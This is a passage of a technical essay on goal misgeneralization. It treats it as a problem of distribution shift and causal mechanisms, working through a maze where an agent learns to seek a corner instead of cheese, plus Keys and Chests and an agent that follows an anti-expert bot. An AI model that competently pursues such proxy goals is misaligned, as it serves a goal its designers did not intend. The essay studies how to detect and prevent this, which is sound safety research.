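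P(y | x) can also change because x omits a relevant variable. Suppose x records only whether the mouse is in the corner, and y records whether there is a reward. The probability of a reward when the mouse is in the corner drops from 0.99 to 0.10, which is a concept shift. If x also includes the cheese's location, the same change is a covariate shift again.

The omission matters most when the agent can't observe the missing variable. Suppose the cheese is out of sight, in either the corner or one other place, and the mouse has a smell sensor that fires in 90% of levels with cheese in the corner and 10% of the rest. In training, the cheese is in the corner 92% of the time even when the sensor is silent, because it is nearly always there. The best policy under R therefore ignores the sensor and always goes to the corner. After the shift, the cheese is in the corner only 1.2% of the time when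 the sensor is silent, so the best response to the same observation is now to go to the other place.

An agent that goes to the corner may be pursuing the corner, or it may now be pursuing the cheese with outdated odds about where the cheese is. Full observation is a good choice for experiments because it rules out the second explanation.

The sensor example also shows how much an estimate depends on choosing the right category. After the shift, the sensor fires in 18% of levels. If observers assume a label shift, they correct for the sensor's known error rates and estimate that the cheese is in the corner in (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10% of levels, which is right. If they assume a covariate shift, they keep the old probability that the cheese is in the corner given each reading, and estimate 93%. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that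 test inputs without labels cannot reveal which of the two shifts has occurred. Observers have to choose based on an assumption about what causes what.

### Keys and Chests

The earlier maze was designed to illustrate a point, so an experiment with a less obvious proxy is a useful test of the scheme. In Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys in a maze. The training levels had two chests for every key, and the test levels reversed that ratio. The reward rule stayed the same.

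The agent can see the relevant state, because the screen shows the whole maze and displays the keys it holds in the top right corner. The right action in each state depends on the keys held, the chests still closed and the distances between things. It is the same before and after the shift, which rules out concept shift. Label shift fits no better than in the earlier maze example, because the situations in which "fetch a key" is correct now come from levels with a different mix of keys and chests, so covariate shift is the remaining option.

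The two goals diverge when the agent holds a key for every closed chest and there are still keys lying around. This can happen in a test level with six keys and three chests, but not in a training level with three keys and six chests. After opening n chests in the training level, the agent can hold at most 3 − n keys while 6 − n chests remain closed, so another key is always useful.

In the test levels, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

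This is a covariate shift, but it would also have been one if the designers had kept the old ratio and painted the chests blue.

### Weighting the rare levels

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. If p is the training distribution and q the later one, then for any function f,

the average of f(x) · q(x)/p(x) under p = the average of f(x) under q.

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's contribution by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. In the maze, a level with the cheese away from the corner gets a weight of 0.90/0.01 = 90, and an ordinary level gets 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10. The corner policy's weighted return in training is 0.10, and the cheese policy's is 1.00. Weighting increases the difference between their returns from 0.01 to 0.90 without collecting new levels or identifying the proxy.

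Reweighting increases variance. Among 10,000 training levels, about 100 have the cheese away from the corner, and these carry 90% of the total weight. A common measure of the effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 10,000² / (100 × 90² + 9,900 × 0.10²), or about 123, so the 10,000 weighted levels are worth about as much as 123 levels drawn directly from the later mix.

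*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 as a compromise. A smaller power gives more stability but a weaker correction. With a power of one half, the weights in the maze become about 9.5 and 0.32. The effective sample size rises to about 1,680, but the rare levels make up only 23% of the weighted total instead of 90%.

Weighting becomes less efficient as the distinguishing levels become rarer. If they made up one training level in 10,000, their weight would be about 9,000, and 10,000 training levels would be worth slightly more than one level from q. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops methods for density ratios with no upper limit. To compute the weights, designers also need to know q or at least have unlabelled levels from it, and before deployment they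 often have neither.

Importance weighting has a further problem in neural networks, where its effect can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but most of it was gone after enough passes through the data. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, with each model's answer decided by a majority vote over nine runs. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

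The likely reason is that a large network can get every training example right, so it never has to sacrifice one example for another. For linear models on data that a line can separate, long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the points lie and not on their importance weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network weights restores some of the influence of importance weights, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed this. The strength of the correction is then awkward to set, because it depends on the size of an unrelated penalty.

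These experiments used classifiers, but the problem also applies to the maze. A network could go to the corner by default and memorize the 100 or so training levels where that is wrong. It would make no mistakes in training, so there would be no errors for a weight of 90 to multiply. In a new maze with the cheese somewhere else, it would still go to the corner.

### When training contains no distinguishing level

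Weighting fails if the later distribution includes situations that had probability zero in training. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted training error equals the later error if the training support covers the later support. Otherwise, the weighted error is lower than the later error for every classifier, provided that the loss is always above zero.

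Suppose the cheese was in the corner in every training level of the maze. Each training level gets a weight of 0.10, and no training level represents the missing 90% of the later distribution. The cheese policy and the corner policy both have a weighted regret of zero, but the corner policy's regret after the shift is 0.90.

Keys and Chests is in this position if every training level keeps strictly to the two-to-one ratio.

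Fang and colleagues propose a repair that uses a small set of labelled examples from the later distribution. Their method sorts these examples into ones that resemble the training data and ones that don't. The first group helps to set the weights, and the second joins the training set directly. In one demonstration the inputs filled a grid of four squares, the training data covered only the two on the left, and there was one extra labelled point in each square. Ordinary weighting worked in one version of the task and failed completely in another, while the repaired method worked in both. For a mouse, the extra points would be levels with the cheese away from the corner and a correct reward. That is a sound remedy, but it amounts to adding distinguishing levels to training. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that if designers have no access to such levels before deployment, their own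 approach may need different assumptions.)

Missing support also makes it harder to justify classifying a shift as covariate shift. Covariate shift requires P(y | x) to stay fixed, but training data contain no evidence about P(y | x) for inputs that never occurred. The agent trained on yellow lines, for example, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Its designers could have declared either choice correct without contradicting any training example.

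### A bound on the later error

If weighting isn't available, one can still ask how much worse a policy might get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known answer. Let H be the class of hypotheses under consideration, which in the maze are policies, and let a policy's error be the probability that it takes the wrong course of action. For every h in H,

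later error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

Two hypotheses in H may disagree with one probability on training inputs and another on later inputs. The disagreement term, D, is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of hypotheses in H (half the "HΔH-divergence" in the original notation). The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and later error that any single hypothesis in H achieves, so it is small if some hypothesis does well in both conditions.

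Suppose H contains only the cheese policy and the corner policy. They disagree in 1% of training levels and 90% of later ones, so D = 0.89. The cheese policy is never wrong, so λ = 0. The corner policy's training error is 0.01, and the bound on its later error is

0.01 + 0.89 + 0 = 0.90,

which is exactly its actual error.

The proof shows why disagreement is the right thing to measure. The corner policy's later error is at most the cheese policy's later error plus the rate at which the two policies later disagree. That rate is at most D more than their rate of disagreement in training. Their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors.

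A cruder bound in the same paper uses the largest change in the probability of any event. In the maze it comes to 0.01 + 1.78, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. It would be the same if the designers left the cheese alone and repainted the walls in 89% of levels. The disagreement term doesn't change with the repainting, because neither policy depends on the walls' colour and they still disagree at a rate of 1%. The bound for the corner policy is then 0.01, which is again its actual error. Of the tools in the covariate-shift literature covered here, the disagreement term comes closest to picking out the shifts that matter for goals.

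This depends on H being tiny. A neural network can represent far more policies, including "go to the corner unless the walls have been repainted, in which case go to the opposite corner". That policy disagrees with the corner policy in exactly the repainted levels, so D for the harmless repainting rises from 0 to 0.89. In general, D tends to be large when the class can distinguish later inputs from training inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergences of this type by training a classifier to do so. A network that takes pixels as input will usually detect some difference, whether or not it is relevant.

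Estimating D from samples makes things worse. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound gains an extra term,

4 · √((2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The number d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the two-policy class d = 1, and with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.19. At d = 1,000 it is about 5.6, for an error that is never more than 1.

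The tight version also applies to every hypothesis in H, so it gives the cheese policy a bound of 0 + 0.89 + 0 = 0.89. The two policies' bounds differ by only 0.01, although one policy will be wrong nine times in ten and the other never. Designers can learn from the disagreement term that the training data leave a choice open, but they can't learn which policy they have, because the term is symmetric between the two.

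### What testing can certify

Testing a finished policy avoids the problem of rich classes, because there is only one policy to assess. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work out what such tests can guarantee. They replace the single training objective with a distribution over many criteria, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. (They call each criterion a "proxy", which is unrelated to a proxy goal.) A self-driving car might have one criterion for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards, so that smoother cruising can't make up for more crashes.

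One theorem bounds the probability that a faulty model passes every check. Suppose we fix a model, then draw 2 · ln(1/δ)/ε criteria at random and check each on ln 2/(2γ²) fresh examples, rounding both numbers up. If the model violates more than a share ε of all criteria by a margin above γ, it passes all the checks with probability at most δ. With ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, we need 120 criteria and 35 examples for each. Neither number depends on the size of the network.

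Suppose each criterion specifies a square for the cheese and requires an average regret of at most 0.05 in levels with the cheese there. If each square appears as often as it does in training, 99% of the criteria put the cheese in the corner. The corner policy violates only the other 1%, so it passes all 120 checks about 30% of the time. The certificate is then true, since the policy does violate fewer than 5% of the criteria. Lowering ε to 0.5% would expose the policy reliably but would require 1,199 criteria. If the designers instead drew the square evenly from 100 possibilities, the corner policy would fail almost immediately. If every criterion put the cheese in the corner, the policy would pass any number of checks.

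Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of criteria. A large collection of near-duplicate criteria can leave an important part of the task untested. They suggest that an AI agent could propose criteria and search for missing ones, though it might share blind spots with the model under test. They leave open how many criteria a model must satisfy in training before we can expect it to satisfy unseen ones, and note that existing complexity measures are often too loose to explain how modern networks generalize.

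Given the theorem, designers therefore have to vary whatever the proxy goal depends on, but they don't have to guess the goal itself.

### Measured against the five requirements

Under covariate shift, two goals can agree in training and diverge later, because two labelling rules can match on common inputs and differ on rare ones. But the covariate shift model does not include the second rule, the proxy, which appeared in the calculations above only as a member of H or as a policy under test.

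These three models of shift do not represent competence. The stuck policy, which stands still whenever the cheese isn't in the corner, has the same errors as the corner policy both before and after the shift. Importance weighting and the tests based on regret therefore can't distinguish the two policies. Only the return on R′ distinguishes them, and R′ is not a function of P(x, y).

A change in P(x) also doesn't identify the situations in which the goals diverge. The disagreement term identifies them when the class contains only two policies, but it loses this ability as the class grows. The definition of covariate shift covers changes in P(x) whatever the cause, including changes that originate in the agent. If a mouse reaches new places because it has learned to squeeze through gaps, the result is a covariate shift, but the model can't predict it because it has no variable for the mouse's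 behaviour.

Of the requirements, the scheme best meets the one that people can use it without knowing the proxy. They can compute the weights from just the two distributions of levels, and they need only R to run the tests. But designers must know something about the conditions of use, and at least a few distinguishing levels must appear in the training or test data.

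## Shift as a change in causal mechanisms

Moving the cheese and painting the walls blue are both covariate shifts, since each changes only how often different levels occur. A causal model distinguishes them by specifying which of the environment's rules changed.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model gives each variable in a system an equation that produces it from its direct causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the equations in the form

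X_i ← f_i(Pa(X_i), N_i).

Pa(X_i) stands for the direct causes of X_i (its parents), N_i is an independent random term, and the function f_i is the causal mechanism. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph, in which no path of arrows may lead back to its starting point. The joint probability of all the variables is then a product with one term per mechanism:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) · … · P(vₙ | paₙ).

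An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for unplanned changes, such as people's tastes drifting over time, as well as deliberate ones.

A hard intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a fixed value, as when someone puts the cheese on the middle square of every maze. The new distribution is given by the truncated factorization, which deletes that variable's term from the product and sets the variable to x in the remaining terms. Combinations with any other value of X get probability zero. This rule explains why intervening differs from observing. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain. The product is P(rain) · P(umbrellas | rain), and deleting the umbrella term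 leaves P(rain) unchanged.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a different one, possibly with different parents, for example by placing the cheese at random or always next to the mouse's starting point. A local intervention applies a function to the value the old mechanism produced, for example by moving the cheese three squares to the right of where it would have been. Richens and Everitt base their theorems about robust agents on local interventions because these can be defined without knowing the causal graph. Soft interventions lack this advantage because the new parents must not create a loop. If the label causes the image, for example, the label can't also depend on the image.

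### How the simpler shifts fit in

Adding noise means applying a fixed move chosen at random, so it is a mixture of local interventions. Noise in the camera and noise in the cheese's position had such different consequences because they alter different mechanisms.

For a prediction task with an input x and a label y, the type of shift depends on the direction of the arrow. If x causes y, the mechanisms are P(x) and P(y | x). Replacing P(x) is a covariate shift, and replacing P(y | x) is a concept shift. If y causes x, as flu causes symptoms, the mechanisms are P(y) and P(x | y), and replacing P(y) is a label shift. (Richens and Everitt use "covariate shift" more loosely, for an intervention on the input even when the label causes it. That generally changes P(y | x) too, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition.)

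In the earlier example, the cheese's location causes the smell sensor's reading, so moving the cheese is a label shift. That is why the correction that assumed a label shift gave the correct figure, 10%.

Training data alone would not have been enough to determine whether x causes y or y causes x. As Richens and Everitt point out, a joint distribution P(x, y) is generally compatible with either direction, so a learner that must cope with both covariate and label shifts must first solve a causal discovery problem.

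### Few mechanisms at a time

The sensor also shows what a causal factorization gains over other ways of splitting the same distribution.

| Probability | In training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Sensor fires, given cheese in corner | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensor fires, given cheese elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sensor fires | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Cheese in corner, given sensor fires | 0.999 | 0.50 |
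| Cheese in corner, given sensor silent | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Moving the cheese changes only the cheese's own term in the top three rows, which follow the arrow from cheese to sensor, but it changes all of the bottom three rows, which run against the arrow.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis generalizes this. It holds that when a distribution changes, usually only a few terms of its causal factorization have changed. The 2022 paper *Phenomenological Causality* gives a reason to expect this. In its example, a child chooses a starting position and a light barrier measures the resulting speed. An older child tends to choose higher positions, which changes the distribution of the cause but not the mechanism. To change the distribution of speeds while preserving the distribution of positions given each speed, someone would have to alter both the child's behaviour and the measuring unit in exactly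 matching ways.

Researchers use the hypothesis to work out causal directions. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each candidate graph by how many of its conditional distributions change between pairs of environments. For two variables, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, prove that the direction is identifiable if either the cause's distribution or the mechanism from cause to effect varies while the other stays fixed. (The proof needs a standard condition that rules out coincidental cancellations.)

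In goal misgeneralization, sparsity explains how skill can survive a shift. If only the cheese's mechanism changes, the walls and the camera still work as they did when the mouse learned to use them. If most mechanisms changed at every shift, the cheese would rarely move without the walls or the camera changing too (as with the 51 movable things in the noise example).

Sparsity is still an assumption. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses a prior under which any given mechanism is unlikely to change. Designed demonstrations of goal misgeneralization can't confirm sparsity, because the experimenters choose what to change. There is also some evidence against relying on sparsity. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) note in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that real data often shift in several ways at once,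 as when satellite images differ in both date and region.

### Three interventions on the maze

Written as a causal model, the maze has these mechanisms:

- walls := a random layout
- corner := the top left square
- cheese position := corner in 99% of levels, a random other square in the rest
- picture := camera(walls, cheese position, mouse position)
- move := policy(picture)
- next mouse position := movement(mouse position, move, walls)
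- R := 1 if the mouse is at the cheese position
- R′ := 1 if the mouse is at the corner

Each time step has its own copy of the picture, the move and the mouse's position, so the arrows never form a loop.

We can now replace one mechanism at a time. The cheese could go to another square in 90% of levels, the walls could follow a new layout that the mouse can still navigate, or the camera could turn the picture upside down. We assume that a mouse that sees the picture upside down gets stuck before it reaches anything.

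| Mechanism replaced | Cheese policy: R, R′ | Corner policy: R, R′ | Result for the corner policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.99, 1.00 | Looks successful |
| Cheese position | 1.00, 0.10 | 0.10, 1.00 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Walls | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.99, 1.00 | Looks successful |
| Camera | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | Capability failure |

This is a clear improvement on P(x, y) because both rewards are variables in the model, so it can represent an agent that fails at one and succeeds at the other. The graph also identifies the mechanism that matters, which is the usual rule for placing the cheese. The cheese's position is a parent of R but not of R′, and the two rewards correlate because of that rule.

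The graph alone does not determine whether the agent stays competent, because that also depends on the policy. A new wall layout could instead cause a capability failure if, for example, it contained one-way doors that the mouse had never encountered.

Designers can make some use of the graph without knowing the proxy. Because they wrote R, they know its parents and can replace the mechanism for each one in turn. In the maze, this includes moving the cheese.

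### An expert and an anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues report two interventions on one trained agent that match the camera and cheese rows of the table. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for the correct next sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner bot was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the correct order, though it could vanish partway through. The agent got no reward for following the bot, but training included a side task of predicting the bot's relative position. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot had gone.

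When the experimenters flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Then they restored the view and swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated as well as ever. It followed the anti-expert past the obstacles to one wrong sphere after another, losing reward as it went. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so competence made the result much worse. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem. (Strictly, this test changed two mechanisms, because the partner also no longer vanished partway.)

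The experiment is good evidence for the causal description, and better than most, because the researchers found the failure in an existing agent instead of designing an environment to produce it. It also shows a gap in the advice to vary the parents of R. The reward depends on the agent's position and the correct order. Training already varied the order in every episode, but this didn't help because the bot's path varied with it. The mechanism that needed replacing was "bot's path := correct order", which doesn't affect the reward for a given path of the agent. Designers therefore have to break the links between the causes of the reward and anything else the agent can observe, and there are many more of these links than there are parents of R. One proposed fix is to train with a wider range of partner bots.

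Some mechanisms never vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user, and that keeps booking them when the user would rather meet by video. They suggest estimating what fraction of such fixed features lead to goal misgeneralization when varied at test time.

### One distribution, several interventions

The distributions before and after a shift don't always determine which intervention caused it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* illustrates this with a fair coin that comes up heads three times in four after someone alters it. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of the original heads into tails.

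The maze has the same ambiguity. A one-way intervention could move the cheese out of the corner in 89.9% of the levels that would have had it there, and leave the other levels unchanged. A swap could move it out of the corner in 90.9% of those levels and into the corner in all the others. Either way, the cheese ends up elsewhere in 90% of levels, so each policy gets the same return under both interventions, provided the cheese is equally likely to be on each of the other squares. But the interventions would have different effects under other starting conditions. If half the original levels had the cheese elsewhere, the one-way intervention would raise that share to 95%, and the swap would lower it to 45%.

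A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. In the causal version, the agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and which intervention has occurred, and updates it after each observation. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese at the bottom of the picture might wonder whether someone moved the cheese or turned the camera over, and it could find out by taking one step upwards. The paper proves that the value of a belief remains piecewise linear and convex under an unknown shift. Standard planning algorithms rely on this property.

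This addresses competence, not goals, because the planner receives the correct reward function. It can be wrong about the camera but not about whether reaching the cheese is rewarded.

### Invariant risk minimization

If mechanisms that link the target to its causes stay fixed while others change, a learner could look for relationships that hold in several training environments and ignore the rest. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. Their motivating example has three equations:

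X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. Least squares gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). In training environments where σ² is 10 and 20, X₂ gets weights of 0.91 and 0.95. The expected squared error is then below 1, whereas predicting Y = X₁ gives errors of 10 and 20. Minimizing training error therefore favors a predictor that relies on X₂. But an intervention that sets X₂ to a million makes the least-squares predictor useless, while it does not affect the causal predictor, Y = X₁.

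There is a warning sign in the training data, because the least-squares weights differ between the two environments. A regression on X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both. Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation Φ of the input for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. The practical version minimizes

the sum over environments e of L_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of L_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

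where L_e is the average error in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when rescaling the prediction can't improve it.

Suppose a learner must predict the reward for walks that end in the corner, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels in one training environment and 10% in another. If the learner uses only the fact that the mouse is in the corner, it predicts the same reward b for every walk, while the true averages are 0.99 and 0.90. With squared error, the slopes are 2b(b − 0.99) and 2b(b − 0.90), which can't both be zero unless b is zero. At b = 0.945, midway between the two averages, the penalty is about 0.014λ. If the learner instead uses whether the mouse is at the cheese, it predicts every reward exactly and the penalty is zero, so a large λ favours predicting from the cheese.

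The same calculation shows that the method fails if the cheese is in the corner in every training environment, however much the walls or colours vary. Both representations then predict the reward perfectly, so both slopes are zero in every environment and no value of λ can separate them. Even if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, the penalty doesn't help when that share is the same in every environment, because 0.99 is then an invariant prediction. Only the ordinary error term favours the cheese, as it would in standard training.

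Requiring the best choice to stay the same across environments is also weaker than requiring the predicted reward to stay the same. A mouse that knows only where the corner is and must pick one target does best to pick the corner in both the 1% and 10% environments. The penalty works in the example because it applies to reward estimates.

Arjovsky and colleagues state that environments must differ in relevant ways, so two random halves of one dataset don't count. Their guarantee covers linear problems, and they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear ones. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs), the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r suitably different environments. For d = 10 and r = 5, that means at least eight. In their experiments, two were often enough.

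Kaur and colleagues compared training methods on images of handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label changed across environments. Ordinary training classified 30.9% of images correctly in the unseen environment. Invariant risk minimization classified 50.0% correctly, no better than guessing, and 39.6% when the digits' rotation shifted as well. Their own method scored 70.4% and 54.1% on the same two tests.

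The advantage came from extra information about how the attribute relates to the label, which the method uses to choose its constraint. If colour and label have a common cause, the representation should be independent of colour, but if the label causes the colour, it should be independent of colour only among examples with the same label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single fixed constraint of this kind works for every type of shift. Their method therefore requires somebody to have already identified the relevant attribute, such as the corner in the maze.

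### Which predictors stay stable

A causal graph lets us work out which predictors a shift will leave intact. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, mark the arrows that may change between environments as unstable. In their framework, a prediction of Y from variables Z is stable if the mechanism that produces Y is stable and no path that carries information from Z to Y includes an unstable arrow.

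Their example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. This made the model dangerous for its intended use, deciding whom to admit. The unstable arrow runs from asthma to intensive care. A predictor that also uses whether the patient went to intensive care is stable, because conditioning on it blocks the path through that arrow.

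Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable predictors in a hierarchy according to how precisely they remove unstable arrows:

| Level | Operation | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditioning on observed variables | Whole paths, often including stable ones |
| 2 | A hypothetical hard intervention on a variable | All arrows into that variable |
| 3 | A counterfactual value of a variable | A single arrow |

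In a linear model, the counterfactual version of a variable Z without the influence of X is Z − λX, where λ is the strength of the arrow from X to Z. Higher levels keep more information, but training data aren't always enough to estimate them.

In the maze, the unstable arrow runs from the corner to the cheese. Predicting the best move from the corner alone relies on that arrow, but predicting it from the visible cheese, the walls and the mouse's position doesn't, so conditioning on them is enough. The mouse with only a smell sensor has to predict the cheese's location, which the unstable mechanism produces, so the condition fails for any predictor it could use.

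The hierarchy identifies the information that a robust policy should use, but it can't determine which information a trained network uses, since the cheese policy and the corner policy receive the same picture.

A model that relies on unstable features can also perform better on average. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals, training on one season and testing on the other three. A model with all the weather features had an average squared error of 51 in the new seasons, compared with 58 for a model restricted to the features that seemed stable. But the full model's errors varied over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the restricted model. Designers who choose by average score, even across several new environments, may therefore choose the model with the worst failures.

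### Where interventions describe a shift badly

Mixtures of interventions on a fixed set of variables can produce any distribution over those variables, as Richens and Everitt observe. Calling a shift an intervention therefore doesn't rule out any distribution. The description is informative only if few mechanisms change and the variables are the right ones.

They also name two kinds of change that interventions don't naturally represent. One is a change in the set of variables. If water bowls appear in mazes that never contained any, the training model has no water-bowl mechanism for an intervention to replace. A modeller can add "number of water bowls := 0" to the training model, but will usually think of it only after the bowls appear.

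The other is selection, where a rule determines which cases enter the data. Suppose a generator makes two independent choices, each with equal probability: it places the cheese in the corner or elsewhere, and it makes the walls open or cluttered. A filter then discards levels that have both cluttered walls and cheese elsewhere. In the remaining levels, the cheese is in the corner two-thirds of the time, the walls are open two-thirds of the time, and cluttered mazes always have the cheese in the corner. The filter has created a proxy that no mechanism in the generator produces. If someone later switches the filter off, the mechanisms that place the cheese and make the walls both appear to have changed, although neither has.

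*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems with one hidden variable. Under fairly broad conditions, a changed selection rule alters the observed mechanism of every variable that directly or indirectly influences selection, while a change in a hidden common cause alters only the observed mechanisms of its direct effects. The paper's algorithm uses this difference to distinguish the two. It needs a causal graph (one learned from data worked about as well as the true one) and assumes that the underlying changes are sparse and independent.

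The hardest problem is dividing the world into variables. Schölkopf and colleagues note that most work on causality assumes the variables are already given. If each pixel of a camera image is treated as a variable, moving a piece of cheese that covers 25 pixels can change 50 of them, so a shift in one mechanism of the maze looks like a shift in dozens of mechanisms. A modeller can also use too few variables. Someone who had only seen cheese in the corner might use a single variable, "target square", for both the cheese's location and the corner, and no intervention on that variable can move the cheese away from the corner.

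## What causal models say about an agent's goals outside training

The causal model of the maze treated the mouse's policy as a fixed mechanism, like the camera. That works for a finished policy, but an agent with a goal might act differently if it knew that the world had changed. A causal influence diagram allows for this. It is a causal graph with chance variables, which the environment produces, decision variables, which the agent sets, and utility variables, which the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. The graph has no mechanism for the decision because the agent's policy supplies one.

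The mouse with the smell sensor, whose cheese is out of sight, fits into a small diagram:

- cheese location (chance) := the corner in 99% of levels, one other place in the rest
- sensor (chance) := fires in 90% of levels with cheese in the corner and 10% of the others
- target (decision) := the corner or the other place, after observing the sensor
- R (utility) := 1 if the target is the cheese location

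This treats a whole walk as a single decision. Richens and Everitt note that the standard models of step-by-step behaviour can be handled the same way, by treating the choice of policy as the decision and the total reward as the utility.

Friedl and colleagues, following Richens and Everitt, define an agent as a map from each intervention to the policy the agent would follow under it. The agent is robustly capable if that policy is optimal for every intervention. In their example, an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the AI is robustly capable, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

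A mouse that pursues the cheese goes to the corner in training, whatever the sensor does. If someone tells it that the cheese is now in the other place in 90% of levels, it goes there when the sensor is silent. A mouse that pursues the corner follows the same policy for every σ.

### Low regret requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to an agent that acts optimally under a very large set of shifts, consisting of every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. In almost all environments that meet the conditions below, anyone who knows the agent's policies under these shifts can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each shift, the recovered probabilities are approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph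 may miss weak arrows.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* argues informally that to keep the utility high despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the utility's direct causes affect the utility, then what affects those causes, and so on.

The proof turns this into a procedure, and the sensor mouse is small enough to show it. Suppose an observer knows that the mouse pursues the cheese but not how often the cheese is in the corner. The observer disables the sensor and announces a mixture: with probability q the cheese stays where the level put it, and otherwise someone moves it to the other place. At q = 1 the mouse goes to the corner, and at q = 0 it goes to the other place. If p is the share of levels with the cheese in the corner, the corner pays qp on average and the other place pays 1 − qp. The mouse therefore switches at

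q = 1/(2p).

If the observer sees a switch at 0.505, p must be 0.99. A mouse with regret of up to 0.01 could switch anywhere between about 0.500 and 0.510, which puts p between 0.98 and 1.00.

The observer infers the sensor's rates in a similar way, by turning the sensor back on and putting the cheese in the corner with probability q and in the other place otherwise. The mouse switches at q = 0.9 when the sensor is silent and at q = 0.1 when it fires. Both switches fit only if the sensor fires 90% of the time with cheese in the corner and 10% of the time with cheese elsewhere. The observer has now recovered the whole causal model from the mouse's choices alone. For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt start next to the utility and work upstream one variable at a time.

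"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" says that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, meaning that the agent's map from shifts to policies contains the same information as a causal model. The theorem doesn't identify such a model inside the agent's network. It also assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced shifts is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge.

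The theorem assumes that no single policy is best under every shift. This assumption fails in the maze when the mouse can see the cheese and nobody tampers with the picture, because "go to the cheese" is then best for any mix of levels. The mouse can then be perfectly robust without knowing how often the cheese is in the corner. The theorem also requires a list of variables that includes every common cause, and robustness to shifts in all of them, including hidden ones. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

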